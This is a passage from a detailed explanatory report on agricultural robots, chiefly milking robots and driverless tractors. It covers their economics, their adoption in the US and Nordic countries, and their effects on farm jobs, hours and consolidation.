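# Agricultural robots: which farm work is being automated, and what it does to jobs, wages and rural economies

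## Farm work, farm robots and why the farm might come first

An agricultural robot, or farm robot, is a machine that senses its surroundings and carries out a farm task without a person steering each movement, though a person may still supervise it. Examples include milking robots, driverless tractors, spray drones, and weeding and fruit-picking machines. Sparrow and Howard (2020) note in *Robots in Agriculture* that there is no agreed definition of a robot, and that the obvious one, a programmable machine with sensors and moving parts, also covers a dishwasher.

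Long before farm robots, machines such as the tractor and the combine harvester, which cuts and threshes grain in one pass, took over the heavy work but left the judgement to the driver. Lowenberg-DeBoer (2022), in *Economics of adoption for digital automated technologies in agriculture*, describes newer technologies as automating some of the decisions as well, such as how deep to sow in a given soil, which seedling is a weed and which fruit is ripe. He writes that on anything larger than a garden, such choices can become "a special kind of drudgery".

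By his chronology, the Dutch firm Lely introduced a milking robot in 1992, satellite guidance for farm equipment followed in 1997, and weeding robots arrived in 2011. Harper Adams University in England grew a field crop using only autonomous machines in 2017, and the American manufacturer John Deere introduced large autonomous tractors in 2022. The milking robot came thirty years before the large autonomous tractor, even though a live cow seems harder for a machine to handle than an empty field. This is largely because of who does each job now and for how many hours.

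### Who works on farms

Agriculture, forestry and fishing employed 916 million people in 2023, about 26 per cent of all workers, according to *Employment indicators 2000–2023 (July 2025 update)* (2025). The report is published by FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, using data from the International Labour Organization (ILO). The share was 46 per cent in Africa and 5 per cent in Europe. According to FAO, the worldwide share fell from 40 per cent in 2000 to its 2023 level, while the real value of farm production rose by 89 per cent. The ILO uses a model to estimate figures for countries that report no data, and Our World in Data, a statistics website, warns in its notes to the series that these estimates are too uncertain for ranking countries.

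Farming employed 8.4 million people in the European Union in 2023, or 3.9 per cent of the workforce, down from 5.2 per cent ten years earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *Decline in EU agricultural jobs highlights sweeping reliance on automation*. The number depends heavily on who counts as a worker. For 2020, Eurostat's *Farmers and the agricultural labour force* gives 8.7 million people employed in agriculture but 17.0 million who regularly worked on farms, most of them part-time. Of those 17.0 million, 86.1 per cent were farmers or members of their families. Among EU farm managers, 57.6 per cent were 55 or over. The decline and ageing have gone further in Japan. In 2026 its farm ministry counted 986,600 self-employed people whose main occupation was farming, fewer than half as many as in 2010, with an average age of 67.7, according to Nippon.com's *Japan’s Agricultural Workforce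 Drops Below 1 Million*.

The United States relies much more on hired farmworkers, people paid to work on a farm who are neither the farmer nor unpaid relatives. In the Current Population Survey, which asks households about their main job, 1.53 million people worked in agriculture for a wage in 2023, about two thirds of the total. Another 698,000 were self-employed and 35,000 worked unpaid on a family farm. The Congressional Research Service's *How Many People Work in Agriculture in the United States?* (2025) compares these figures with the 2022 Census of Agriculture, which counted 2.2 million hired workers, 3.2 million self-employed and 1.5 million unpaid. The census includes hobby farmers, farmers who are mostly retired and anyone a farm hired at any point in the year, and it probably counts some people more than once. The household survey undercounts, because it covers only residents and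 so misses workers on H-2A visas, which are for seasonal foreign farmworkers. A forecast that robots will replace "half of farmworkers" could therefore mean very different numbers of people, depending on the source.

A farm's hired labour costs depend on what it grows. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Farm Labor* puts wages and contract labour at 40 per cent of production expenses on American fruit and nut farms and 42 per cent in greenhouses and nurseries, compared with 12 per cent for all farms. Machines already do most of the work on field crops such as grain, oilseeds and cotton, which grow on large areas, while speciality crops (fruit, vegetables, nuts and nursery plants) still need a lot of hand labour.

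### Four kinds of farm task

*Sensing, Thinking, Doing* (Onel, Brito and colleagues, 2025) sorts farm AI by whether it reproduces human perception, cognition or execution. A working robot needs all three, and farm tasks differ mainly in which of them is hard.

The simplest job for a farm robot is driving over a field, which covers ploughing, sowing, blanket spraying and cutting grain. The machine must sense its own position, usually by satellite, and detect a ditch, a person or a blocked seed tube, but it doesn't need to distinguish one wheat plant from another. It decides what path to take, where to turn and when to stop. It then holds a straight line and raises or lowers the tool behind it.

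A machine that weeds or thins lettuce plant by plant has to find every seedling in a moving camera image, tell crop from weed, and locate each plant precisely enough to hit it and miss its neighbour. It must then decide which plants to spare. The action can be crude, such as a blade that flicks in and out of the row or a short squirt of herbicide, but it must be timed precisely because a late stroke kills the lettuce.

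Harvesting is either bulk or selective. In bulk harvesting, a machine cuts, pulls or shakes the whole crop loose in one pass, ripe or not. This suits plants that ripen together and tolerate rough handling, and for a machine it is mostly another form of driving over a field. In selective harvesting, the picker takes only the ripe items and leaves the rest to grow, so the same row must be picked repeatedly. A robot doing this must find fruit among leaves, judge its ripeness, locate the stem, decide whether and from which side to reach in, and grip and detach fruit that bruises easily.

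Torres, D'Oliveira and Duque (2026), in *Towards a Unified Taxonomy of Agricultural Harvesting Technologies*, argue that automation and selectivity are separate properties of a harvester. A combine that steers itself and adjusts its own cutting height is highly automated but still harvests in bulk. A harvester is selective only when its sensing determines where it acts, fruit by fruit. The distinction also matters financially, since harvesting may account for 30 to 50 per cent of total production costs, especially in fruit and other high-value crops.

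The fourth kind of farm work is tending animals, which means milking, feeding and cleaning out. A milking robot must identify the cow that has walked in, check whether she is due for milking, locate four teats while she shifts her weight, and attach a cup to each. This is delicate work, but it happens indoors every day of the year, and the cow comes to the machine.

Onel and colleagues also examined what inventors have worked on, using more than 5 million American patents granted between 2003 and 2023. Of the AI content in farm patents, 68.2 per cent fell under cognition, 20.7 per cent under perception and 11.1 per cent under execution. These figures probably understate the interest in robots, because the largest item under cognition, at 44 per cent, is "planning and control", which a machine needs to drive itself or move an arm. Still, the split fits the general picture that it is easier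 to build AI that advises farmers than robots that handle delicate crops such as strawberries.

### The case for an early market, and the case against

Payne (2010), in *The potential of agriculture as a market for robotics*, wrote that agriculture "may be the largest potential market for robotics" by revenue, provided that running the robots costs less in total than conventional methods. Ten years later, the market research firm IDTechEx attached no such condition when it called the change "a question of when and not if" (Edwards, 2020, *Agricultural robots and AI*). IDTechEx sells forecasts to the industry it forecasts, which is a reason to treat its verdict with some caution. Payne's claim is also about the size of the market, and IDTechEx's is about whether the change will happen. Neither shows that farms will adopt robots early, which depends on further premises, some sounder than others.

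Farm tasks are repetitive. A picker makes the same few movements thousands of times a day, so a single engineering solution can be used a very large number of times. But the work varies more than factory work does. One of Sparrow and Howard's main doubts is that plants differ in foliage, height, structure and fruit, and animals in size, shape and behaviour, and that many of the robots proposed for weeding and picking cannot handle this variation. IDTechEx acknowledged part of this problem. Its account of fruit picking with cameras and robotic arms included a follow-up sweep by hand for hidden fruit, perhaps 20 per cent of the crop, which means the grower must still find a crew.

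Growers can reduce variation by replanting orchards in flat, even walls of branches and breeding crops that ripen uniformly. According to Torres and colleagues, ordinary mechanised harvesting tends to require slopes below roughly 12 to 15 per cent, long rows without stones or stumps, and in some cases about six metres of clear ground at the row ends for turning. They expect advanced automation to relax some of these requirements by making machines better able to adapt to the field. Sparrow and Howard are less hopeful, at least for the near term, and point out that rebuilding a farm to suit a robot favours those with the capital to do it.

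The premises about safety are stronger. Farm vehicles move slowly, and a private field has few bystanders. Edwards reports IDTechEx's view that these conditions, along with controlled and predictable surroundings, make autonomy on a farm "much simpler than a car". This seems right when the comparison is with a city street. But vehicles on private land are still subject to the law, and in 2020 the same firm named legislation, in California among other places, as a hindrance. Fields are also less predictable after a week of rain, when wheels slip and mud covers the lenses. Sparrow and Howard add drought, fire and flood, as well as new weeds and pests that may force a redesign.

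Scarce labour is the argument for farm robots that farmers make most often. Real wages for non-supervisory farmworkers in the United States grew by 1.9 per cent a year over the decade to 2024, which the USDA Economic Research Service finds consistent with growers' reports that workers had become harder to find. But scarce labour can still be cheap, and a buyer working out what a robot would save counts only the price of labour. In 2024 the farm wage was $18.12 an hour and the comparable wage outside farming was $30.13, so a machine that replaces an hour of farm labour saves about 60 per cent as much as one that replaces an hour of average work elsewhere.

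Finally, farmers are used to buying machinery, and they have dealers, mechanics and credit. Lowenberg-DeBoer counts satellite positioning among the most rapidly adopted farm technologies in history. He notes that variable-rate fertilising, in which the dose changes from spot to spot, has spread more slowly, although much the same farmers could have bought both. A pooled analysis he cites found that economic benefit was the most reliable predictor of adoption. Familiarity with machines makes farmers willing to consider a robot, but probably does little more than that. A farm with thin margins and a recent bad harvest may also be unable to borrow for a machine that would pay for itself in the long run.

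The reasons for expecting farms to automate first apply to different tasks. Driving over a field is slow, takes place on open ground and involves simple decisions, but one person already covers a large area, so there is little labour left to save. Labour is scarce and costly in fruit picking, where the plants vary most and the handling is hardest. Milking is one of the few jobs that combine a lot of labour with a fairly controlled setting, which partly explains the odd chronology.

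### When a robot pays

Short seasons are the other half of the explanation, and a simple rule shows why. A robot pays when

(yearly ownership and upkeep cost ÷ hectares per year) + supervision and energy per hectare < wage × hours saved per hectare.

Suppose a hypothetical machine costs $300,000, lasts six years and needs $20,000 of upkeep a year. The purchase price works out to $50,000 a year, so the machine costs $70,000 a year in total, leaving out supervision and energy for now. That is $140 a hectare if it covers 500 hectares and $700 a hectare if it covers 100. If it saves 20 hours of work per hectare at a wage of $20 an hour, it saves $400 a hectare and breaks even at $70,000 ÷ $400 = 175 hectares a year.

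A machine's utilisation is the number of hectares or hours it works in a year, and a short season limits it. A milking robot can work all year, but a robot that picks a crop with a six-week harvest stands idle for the other forty-six weeks unless it can move to another crop or region. This is why IDTechEx thought commercial success in fruit picking would depend on platforms that work across the seasons of several crops.

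The wage matters just as much. At $10 an hour the same machine needs 350 hectares to break even, and at $5 it needs 700. The break-even area also depends on the hours saved. If the task took only two hours per hectare, as driving tasks may, the saving at $20 an hour is $40 per hectare and the break-even area is 1,750 hectares. A driverless tractor would break even on a smaller area than this, because the farm would own a tractor anyway and only the extra cost of the autonomy counts.

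Supervision costs can make an otherwise profitable robot unprofitable. Suppose the hypothetical machine takes five hours to cover a hectare and someone paid $30 an hour has to watch it the whole time. That adds $150 a hectare, which cuts the net saving to $250 and raises the break-even area from 175 hectares to 280. If the same person can watch five machines, supervision costs $30 a hectare and the break-even area falls to about 189 hectares. The number of machines per person is called the supervision ratio, and Edwards describes how a high ratio could change the size of farm machines. Tractors are large partly because each needs a driver, and a wider, more powerful tractor lets that driver do more work. Without a driver in each machine, several small, slow ones may do the work of one big one.

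The rule counts only labour. A weeding robot may also save herbicide, and a milking robot may raise milk yield, so a buyer would add those gains to the right-hand side. Lowenberg-DeBoer adds benefits that are harder to measure, such as free time and flexible hours, which can matter more than profit on a family farm where nobody draws a wage.

### From hours saved to jobs lost

A machine that pays for the farmer reduces the work in each tonne of produce. What happens to employment depends on how many tonnes farms then grow:

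labour = labour per tonne × tonnes.

Suppose a machine halves the labour needed per tonne, growers pass on part of the saving by cutting the price 10 per cent, and buyers respond by buying 10 per cent more. Employment then falls by 45 per cent, to 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 of its original level.

Economists call the fall in labour demand when a machine takes over a task, here the halving, the displacement effect. The productivity effect is the rise in labour demand when cheaper production leads to more output, here the extra 10 per cent. Onel and colleagues, who draw on task-based models of this kind, call the net result for agriculture theoretically ambiguous. It is, but labour's share of costs narrows the range of likely results. Labour is about 40 per cent of expenses on American fruit farms, so a machine that halved it would lower total costs by at most about 20 per cent, even if the machine were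 free. To keep employment steady, a price cut of that size would have to double output, but people do not usually buy twice as many apples because they are 20 per cent cheaper. Where a machine replaces most of the labour in a crop, the displacement effect should normally be larger than the productivity effect.

Work that was not getting done is an exception. Sparrow and Howard observe that growers now leave some produce to waste because they cannot pick it in time or picking it costs too much, and a robot could bring it to market without taking anybody's job. Unfilled posts also reduce the number of people who lose work. If a region's farms want 100 workers at the going wage and can find only 70, a 45 per cent fall in demand for workers leaves 55 posts, so 15 people lose work instead of the 45 who would have if every post had been filled.

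Finally, machines create new tasks, such as supervising, repairing or programming them. These tasks add work, though not necessarily for the people who lost it. Sparrow and Howard expect job losses to outweigh these gains because one person can typically supervise several robots. They also think jobs building and servicing the machines are unlikely to appear where the old jobs disappear.

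## The milking robot

In the 1980s, engineers worked out how to attach milking cups automatically, and the first milking robots went on sale a few years later. The most common type, the box robot, is a stall that milks one cow at a time with nobody present. Farms have used these machines for more than thirty years, so there is a fairly long record of what happened to the farms that bought them, the people who used to do the milking, and the farms that didn't buy them.

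### How a box robot works

*Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States* (McFadden and Raff, 2026), a study for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), describes how a robot milks a cow. Each cow wears a collar with an electronic sensor. When she walks up to the box, largely for the concentrated feed she gets inside, the machine reads the collar and opens the gate if she is due for milking. The robot washes her teats to remove manure and stimulate her to let down her milk. Lasers or ultrasound locate the teats in three dimensions, and a robotic arm attaches the four cups one after another. Sensors record the yield from each quarter of the udder and measure properties of the milk such as the cell count, which can reveal mastitis, a common and costly inflammation. After the cups come off, the robot cleans the teats again and coats them with iodine, and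 the exit gate opens.

With a conventional milking parlour, the herd walks to a separate room two or three times a day at fixed hours, and people do most of these steps for every cow.

A barn suits a robot because the cows come to the machine all year round. The milking box stands in one place, next to its power, water and milk pipe, and the stall limits how far the cow can move. At three milkings a day, 60 cows make 180 visits, or one every eight minutes around the clock, which is roughly why the industry plans for 50 to 75 cows per box.

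In the years McFadden and Raff studied, a box cost $150,000 to $200,000, plus $20,000 to $25,000 a year in maintenance. If it lasts ten years, that comes to $35,000 to $45,000 a year before interest, or about $580 to $750 for each of 60 cows. A farm with 30 cows would pay twice as much per cow, since it would use only half the machine's capacity.

Since 2010 manufacturers have also offered farms with very large herds a robotic carousel, a slowly turning platform with several robot arms. It needs one operator, while an ordinary carousel in the United States needs four to six. A system with 30 stalls costs about $2 million and can handle some 1,200 cows, so it is cheaper per cow than a set of boxes. Even so, McFadden and Raff estimate that fewer than ten American farms had one in 2024.

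### Where the robots are

Box robots spread first through northern Europe. The first three Nordic farms with milking robots date from 1996, in Denmark, according to *Development of AMS [Automatic Milking System] in the Nordic countries* by Justesen, Manninen and colleagues. By the end of 2014, the Nordic countries had 4,293 such farms, with 6,894 boxes. Danish robot farms averaged 2.8 boxes and Norwegian ones 1.0. At the end of 2020, robot farms produced 38 per cent of Nordic milk, according to Dairy Global's *Nordic region* (2022).

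Norway has since gone much further, and in 2025 robots collected 69 per cent of its milk, according to *Statistikksamling fra Ku- og Geitekontrollen 2025* (Mikalsen, Smistad and Roalkvam), the herd statistics of the dairy cooperative Tine. In Denmark, 40 per cent of the herds in the national milk-recording scheme had robots in July 2026, and these herds had 34 per cent of the cows, according to SEGES (2026), a Danish farm research and advisory centre. The most recent worldwide count McFadden and Raff give is from 2017, when farms had more than 35,000 boxes, the vast majority in Europe.

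American farmers have been slower to adopt milking robots, which accounted for 4 per cent of the country's milk in 2016 and 6 per cent in 2021. McFadden and Raff give the share of dairy farms with box robots in 2021 as 3 per cent in one part of their paper and 4 per cent in another.

### Do they pay? The American study

McFadden and Raff used USDA's survey of farm finances, which covers dairy farms with at least ten cows. They pooled five rounds from 2000 to 2021 to study dairy technology in general, but only the 2016 and 2021 rounds included questions about robots. That left 2,253 farms for the robot analysis. At national adoption rates, about 50 of them would have had robots. The true number may differ because the survey doesn't sample farms of every size in equal proportion, but it is unlikely to be large.

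Profit here means the net return per hundredweight of milk (100 pounds, or about 45 kilograms). This is income from milk, cattle and other dairy sources minus all costs, including equipment and the family's unpaid hours, which USDA values at roughly what farmers earn in jobs off the farm. By this measure, American dairying as a whole has made a profit in only three years since 2000.

The averages below are in 2021 dollars per hundredweight. McFadden and Raff could not publish figures for robot farms with fewer than 50 cows because there were too few such farms.

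| Cows | Robots? | Paid labour | Family labour | Equipment, buildings and animals | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–149 | Yes | 1.32 | 5.30 | 4.97 | −3.89 |
| 50–149 | No | 1.01 | 9.22 | 6.81 | −13.57 |
| 150–499 | Yes | 1.17 | 1.71 | 6.69 | −5.03 |
| 150–499 | No | 2.10 | 2.53 | 5.48 | −5.41 |
| 500 or more | Yes | 2.36 | 0.86 | 3.84 | 2.74 |
| 500 or more | No | 2.48 | 0.47 | 3.99 | −1.30 |

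The large gap in family labour on the smaller farms is probably due in part to herd size, because the robot farms in that group averaged 117 cows and the others 82, and larger herds take less labour per hundredweight anyway. The middle group is a fairer comparison, because its herds were almost the same size (264 and 259 cows). Robot farms there spent $1.75 less on paid and family labour combined, but their capital costs were $1.21 higher. The difference in capital costs could be due to chance, but it is about what one would expect from buying several robots. Most of the labour saving seems to have gone into paying for the machines, and net returns were nearly equal.

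McFadden and Raff then tried to isolate the effect of the robot. In an ordinary regression that adjusted for herd size, land, education, net worth, costs, state, year and other factors, robot farms came out $1.00 per hundredweight ahead. The p-value was 0.176, so a gap at least this large would turn up about 18 per cent of the time if robots made no difference.

McFadden and Raff's preferred estimate comes from a model with two equations. The first predicts how likely each farm is to have a robot, given its characteristics. The second relates net returns to that prediction and similar controls, allowing for hidden traits that affect both the purchase and the profit. With this model, the estimated gain rises to $3.15 per hundredweight and is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. In their summary, they call this a 13 per cent increase in net returns, but the 13 per cent is the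 gain as a share of the milk price, $23.65.

### The robot or the farmer?

The farmers who bought robots had an average net worth of $5.7 million, compared with $3.4 million for the rest, and about twice as many cows. Nearly all had some college education, compared with 71 per cent of the others. Their newest barns were about nine years old on average, while those on farms without robots were 17. The regressions adjust for wealth, herd size and education but not for the age of the barn, and a new barn could easily improve a herd's health and yield even without robots.

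The two-equation model is meant to account for differences that the survey missed. Such a model is most convincing when it includes a factor that affects whether a farm buys a robot but has no other connection to profit, such as the distance to the nearest robot dealer. McFadden and Raff instead predicted adoption from land, net worth, the use of a parlour, and spending on labour and feed, all of which are directly related to profit. Separating the robot's effect from the characteristics of the farms that buy it therefore depends heavily on the model's mathematical assumptions.

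The correction also tripled the estimate, which is surprising. It would usually be expected to shrink the estimate, because of the concern that good managers buy robots and would have done well without them. The estimate grew because the model implies that robot buyers had hidden traits that made them less profitable than similar farms. That could be true if farms turn to robots when they are struggling to find milkers, but it is a lot to infer from so few robot farms.

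It is also unclear where the $3.15 would come from. Both regressions hold costs per hundredweight constant, so the gain cannot be a saving on labour. McFadden and Raff attribute it to higher productivity or revenue. Robot farms with 50 to 149 cows did get more milk per cow, 214 hundredweight a year against 182, and were far more likely to milk three times a day. But higher yields mostly raise profit per hundredweight by spreading costs over more milk, and the regressions already control for that. The gain would then have to come from a higher milk price or more income from cattle and other sources, and $3.15 seems a lot for those.

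Older studies reviewed by McFadden and Raff found smaller effects. A comparison of 62 Dutch farms in 2007 found no significant difference in margins, although robot farms earned more per full-time worker, and a 2012 study of 400 Dutch farms found no difference either. In a simulation of American farms in 2017, robots did better than parlours for herds of 120 and 240 cows if the robots lasted ten years, milking labour fell to 45 minutes per robot, yields rose slightly and the farm needed no new building. These results are closer to the plain regression's $1.00 than to $3.15. On a medium-sized farm, a robot probably covers its cost, perhaps with a little left over, and most of the benefit is fewer hours of work.

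In 2021, 13 per cent of American dairy farms with 150 to 499 cows had milking robots, compared with 3 per cent of larger farms and almost none of those with fewer than 50 cows. The USDA Economic Research Service points out in *Robotic milking gains ground, especially among midsized dairies* that families on the smallest farms do the milking unpaid, so a robot saves them little cash to help repay the loan. The largest farms already have low labour costs per hundredweight and would have to convert working parlours to make room for robots.

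### Did robots make Norwegian farms bigger?

Robots now collect most of Norway's milk, although most Norwegian farms are too small for a robot by American standards. The average herd in Tine's 2025 statistics was 34 cows, barely half of what one robot can handle. Some researchers have argued that robots changed the structure of the whole industry.

Norway's first milking robot arrived in 2000. Over the next 18 years the number of dairy farms fell from about 21,000 to under 9,000, while the average herd grew from 14.4 cows to 27.9. National output stayed close to 1.5 billion litres a year. By the end of 2018, the 24 per cent of farms with robots produced 47 per cent of the milk.

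In 2014 Norwegian researchers interviewed 41 people on 26 robot farms in Rogaland, a county in the south-west. The most common reasons for buying a robot were a more flexible working day and lighter work. Farmers also wanted to keep up with technology and have a farm their children would be willing to take over. None of them mentioned higher profits, and one said the family had known the finances would not improve.

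The researchers' explanation of consolidation, published in 2019, starts from those motives. A cowshed wears out after 25 or 30 years. A family that wants to stay in dairying and have a normal social life replaces it with one built around a robot. The loan is large and the robot can milk about 70 cows, so the family buys or rents more milk quota, the right to sell a set amount of milk, and fills the barn. The farms in the study increased their quotas by an average of 79 per cent. Norway produces almost all its milk for its own consumers, so when some farms expand, others have to shrink or close. Nobody intended the consolidation, and according to the researchers even the politicians mostly loosened the quota rules reluctantly, after farmers and technology had already changed.

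The account of why people bought robots is believable, although the interviews covered only farmers who had invested, in an unusually production-minded region. The claim about the whole industry is weaker, mainly because the timing doesn't fit. If robots had been the main cause, the number of dairy herds should have fallen faster as robots spread. Rates calculated from Mikalsen and colleagues' herd counts show a decline of about 5.0 per cent a year from 2000 to 2006, when robots were still rare, and 5.2 per cent a year from 2006 to 2018, when they spread quickly. The decline then slowed to 3.7 per cent a year from 2018 to 2025, while robots' share of the milk rose from 47 to 69 per cent. Herd size also began to grow faster before most of the robots arrived. The average herd gained only about four cows between 1979 and 1999, then grew by almost 4 per cent a year from 2002 to 2006.

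Changes in quota rules fit the timing of the decline in farm numbers better than the arrival of milking robots does. Norway introduced quotas in 1983 and for years gave farmers little room to expand. In 1997 the state began buying quotas from farmers who were leaving and passing part of them on to growing farms. It allowed private trading within regions in 2002 and renting in 2008. *Strukturutvikling i norsk melkeproduksjon frem mot 2040* (Gran, Rustad and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by Tine, finds that farm numbers fell especially fast just after 2000, when the quota system was changing a great deal. Policy may have followed technology in 2008, but that is harder to believe for the 2002 change, which came two years after Norway's first milking robot.

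Part of the decline in herds also came from mergers. Extra subsidies encouraged neighbours to combine their herds into joint farms, whose number rose from 146 in 1995 to 1,973 in 2008. Each merger removed at least one herd from the statistics, even if nobody left dairying. Of the 26 robot farms in the interviews, 19 were joint farms. Some of those families may have merged to afford a robot, in which case the two explanations overlap.

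Rising yields also reduced the number of farms. With national output fixed, more milk per cow means fewer cows, and so fewer farms at any given herd size. If yields had not changed, the growth in average herd size from 14.4 to 27.9 cows would have left about 10,700 farms in 2018. There were about 8,150, so higher yields account for roughly 2,500 of the farms that disappeared.

Prices and building costs also matter. According to research that Gran and colleagues summarise, building a new barn in the western county of Vestland does not pay for fewer than 35 cows. From 2034 Norwegian law will require farms to let cows move freely indoors instead of tying them in stalls, and 44 per cent of herds were still in tie-stall barns in 2025. Earlier estimates put the cost of converting all these barns at 18 to 22.8 billion kroner. A farmer who has to pay for a conversion may decide to expand or to retire,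 with or without a robot. Quotas have hardly limited production since mid-2024, because demand for milk rose and the authorities let farms produce almost freely. The number of herds still fell by 2.6 per cent in 2025, so competition for quota cannot be the only reason farms are closing.

In other countries too, dairy farms have consolidated without robots or adopted robots without growing much. In 1987 half of American dairy cows were in herds of more than 80. By 2017 that midpoint had risen to 1,300 cows, and robots contributed almost nothing to the increase. Canadian farms that installed robots expanded by only about 10 per cent, from a median of 77 cows to 85, presumably because they already had enough cows to use a robot fully. Danish herds milked by robots are smaller than other Danish herds, averaging 236 cows against 313 by SEGES's counts.

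Robots seem to favour farms that can fill one to four or five boxes. In Norway, reaching that size meant growing, so a family with 15 cows that bought a robot had a strong reason to look for 30 more. In a country of very large herds, the same machine may help a family-sized farm survive. Gran and colleagues note that this kind of technology has let Norwegian families run bigger herds without hiring employees, which many prefer not to do. Robots probably had more effect on which Norwegian farms grew, and by how much, than on how many closed.

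### What happened to the work

A robot takes over most of the milking, but the total saving in labour is modest. One review found reductions of up to 18 per cent, while other studies found that people worked about the same total hours but on different tasks. Someone still has to bring in cows that don't come to the robot, check the data for signs of illness, clean the machine and deal with breakdowns, as well as feed the calves and look after the herd.

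In Rogaland, the farmers who had expanded spent about as long in the barn as before because they had more animals. They worked longer outdoors, growing feed on more land and spreading more manure. "It's more of everything," one of them said. Most were still glad they had bought the robot, which had ended the heavy lifting and the fixed milking times. One farmer could help their children with homework at two in the afternoon, and another could attend their own children's activities before going to the barn.

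Despite this flexibility, the farmer is in practice on call. The robot runs day and night and can break down at any hour, and with 60 cows depending on it, the fault can't always wait until morning. Holidays can be harder to arrange too, because a relief worker has to understand the machine, and some farmers spent their time off answering phone calls about it. A few deliberately kept only 40 to 50 cows per robot, giving up income so that it wouldn't have to run around the clock.

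The American data show a similar pattern. On farms with 50 to 149 cows, operators with robots worked 0.19 hours per hundredweight of milk and those without worked 0.35. But the robot farms had more cows and more milk per cow, so the gap in hours per farm was much smaller. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 4,800 operator hours a year on a robot farm and 5,200 on one without, a difference of less than a tenth. On farms with 150 to 499 cows, operators with robots worked more per hundredweight, 0.088 hours against 0.063, perhaps because they took on tasks that employees used to do.

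Employees' work shrinks most on farms of that size. The difference in paid labour, 93 cents per hundredweight, comes to about $57,000 a year for a herd of 264 cows. At $18 an hour, that is around 3,100 hours, or one and a half full-time jobs. Some of those jobs may already have been vacant. Dairies in California and Wisconsin report shortages of workers and trouble keeping the ones they have, according to Choices' *Labor Constraints and Automation Trends in California and Wisconsin Dairy Farming*, and some may have bought a robot because they couldn't fill a post.

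In Norway, farm families had done most of the work that disappeared. National milk output was fixed, so higher productivity could not replace that work by increasing production. The farmers who expanded often worked more. But there were about 60 per cent fewer farms in 2018 than in 2000, so each remaining farm would have needed two and a half times as many hours to keep total hours steady. Nothing in the interviews suggests an increase that large.

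## The driverless tractor

Automating tractor driving can save much less labour than automating milking, and the industry has done it in stages. In the late 1990s North American farmers began to fit light bars, rows of lamps that use a satellite position to show drivers how far they have strayed from their line. Automatic steering, which also turns the wheels, reached the American market around 2003. Lowenberg-DeBoer reports that light-bar use peaked in 2009 at 79 per cent of farm-supply dealers, who spread fertiliser and spray crops for many American farmers. Automatic steering has since almost completely replaced light bars. Small farms have been slower to adopt satellite guidance, perhaps because they often buy their machinery second-hand. In 2016, 78 per cent of the largest American maize farms used it, but only 9 per cent of the smallest.

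A driver with automatic steering still watches for obstacles, notices blocked seed tubes and decides when to stop. Automating those tasks has taken longer than manufacturers expected. In 2011 John Deere, Case IH and Kinze said they were close to introducing driverless tractors to pull grain carts, which collect grain from the combine during harvest. Seven years later no such product was widely available, according to The Star's *US startup hopes to bring driverless tractors into the mainstream* (2018). Most of the multinational manufacturers have now announced that they will automate the whole maize and soybean cycle by 2030, researchers say in Purdue Commercial AgCast's *When Will Autonomous Farm Equipment Actually Pay?* (2026). The delay with grain carts is a reason to treat that date with caution.

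### Planting without a driver

In spring 2026 Quint Pottinger, who grows about 810 hectares of crops in Kentucky, became the first American farmer to plant his entire crop autonomously, according to *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026). Three years of drought had already forced him to cut fertiliser, employees and equipment. He sold two large tractors and two 16-row planters and replaced them with a 135-horsepower tractor, an 8-row planter and a conversion kit from Sabanto, an Iowa company.

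The kit has to track the tractor's position and heading. An ordinary satellite position can be wrong by several metres, so a fixed receiver at a known location measures the error and sends a correction, here over the mobile network. This keeps the tractor accurate to within a centimetre on each pass, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Innovative farmer plants entire crop autonomously*. Software turns the farmer's instructions into a path. Cameras and infrared sensors on the cab and the front of the tractor detect obstacles. A separate monitor on the planter measures seed rate, depth and contact with the soil, and sends an alert when something goes wrong.

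The tractor stops and requests help when it needs a decision. At the end of a field, it sends Pottinger pictures from its four cameras and requests permission to cross to the next one, he explains in PBS's *Driverless tractor helps Kentucky farmer boost efficiency*. After crossing, it needs his permission again before it starts planting. When an alert arrives, he can fix the problem remotely, let the tractor carry on, or send it to a meeting point where someone can inspect it.

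People still have to refill the tractor. *Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm* (Miller, 2026) describes a plan in which Pottinger or one of his two employees visits it in the morning, at noon and in the evening, and Pottinger checks it from home at about 11 p.m. Driverless tractors are not allowed on public roads, so he gave up some land and kept other fields because they were next to each other. A person still drives the combine.

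The new tractor is slow. Pottinger had trouble with seed depth at 3.5 miles an hour, so he slowed to 2.8, which added an hour and a half to one field. He told Strip-Till Farmer, in *Autonomy takes the wheel*, that the lost time didn't matter because the tractor planted all night. It runs for up to 20 hours a day, while each of his old tractors averaged six to eight.

Pottinger puts his planting costs at $828 an hour, down from $2,800. This exaggerates the saving, because the old machines covered more ground in an hour. If the old pair worked seven hours a day for the 23 days that planting used to take, the cost fell by roughly half, from about $560 a hectare to $290. Both hourly figures are very high. At $828 an hour, the 304 hours he planned would cost about $252,000, close to the $280,000 that Miller gives for the tractor, kit and planter, so Pottinger seems to have counted most of the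 purchase against a single season. The drop in investment is more informative. Strip-Till Farmer puts the new equipment at about $200,000 and the old at $750,000.

### What is on sale

Sabanto's kit costs $70,000. In April 2026 the company supported 200 to 300 of them in the United States, Canada and Australia, mostly on mid-sized tractors that till, sow or mow. Gray reports in *Autonomy for Tillage* that Deere's autonomous upgrades and OutRun, a conversion kit from the manufacturer AGCO, went on limited commercial sale in 2025. A Deere manager told Gray that dozens of the company's units had tilled fields that year. Mark (2026) reports in *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* that OutRun could also till by November 2026. Tillage is a natural place to start because it is simple, and a crooked pass does less harm than a badly sown row.

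Other companies design their tractors to be driverless from the start. The Dutch firm AgXeed sells tracked machines with no cab, and the American firm Amos Power hopes to follow with an 85-horsepower electric one, according to Hill's *More driverless tech for Amos Power's 85hp electric tractor* (2026). For orchards, Kubota and the software company Agtonomy are extending a pilot to a low tractor that can spray, mow and cultivate, according to Martin's *Kubota Boosts Smart Tractor Pilot Program* (2026). In China, tractors without cabs already work on thousands of hectares, according to TopAgrar's *W Chinach autonomiczne ciągniki pracują już na tysiącach hektarów* (2026).

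These numbers are still far smaller than those for milking robots. Kentucky's agriculture department estimated that fewer than 50 American farms planted without a driver in 2026.

### How little labour there is to save

The labour that a tractor needs for one pass over a field is

hours per hectare = 1 ÷ (hectares per hour × machines per person).

A tractor that covers 5 hectares an hour needs 0.2 hours of labour per hectare with a driver. If one person oversees four such tractors, the figure falls to 0.05. This saves nine minutes of labour per hectare, worth $4.50 at $30 an hour.

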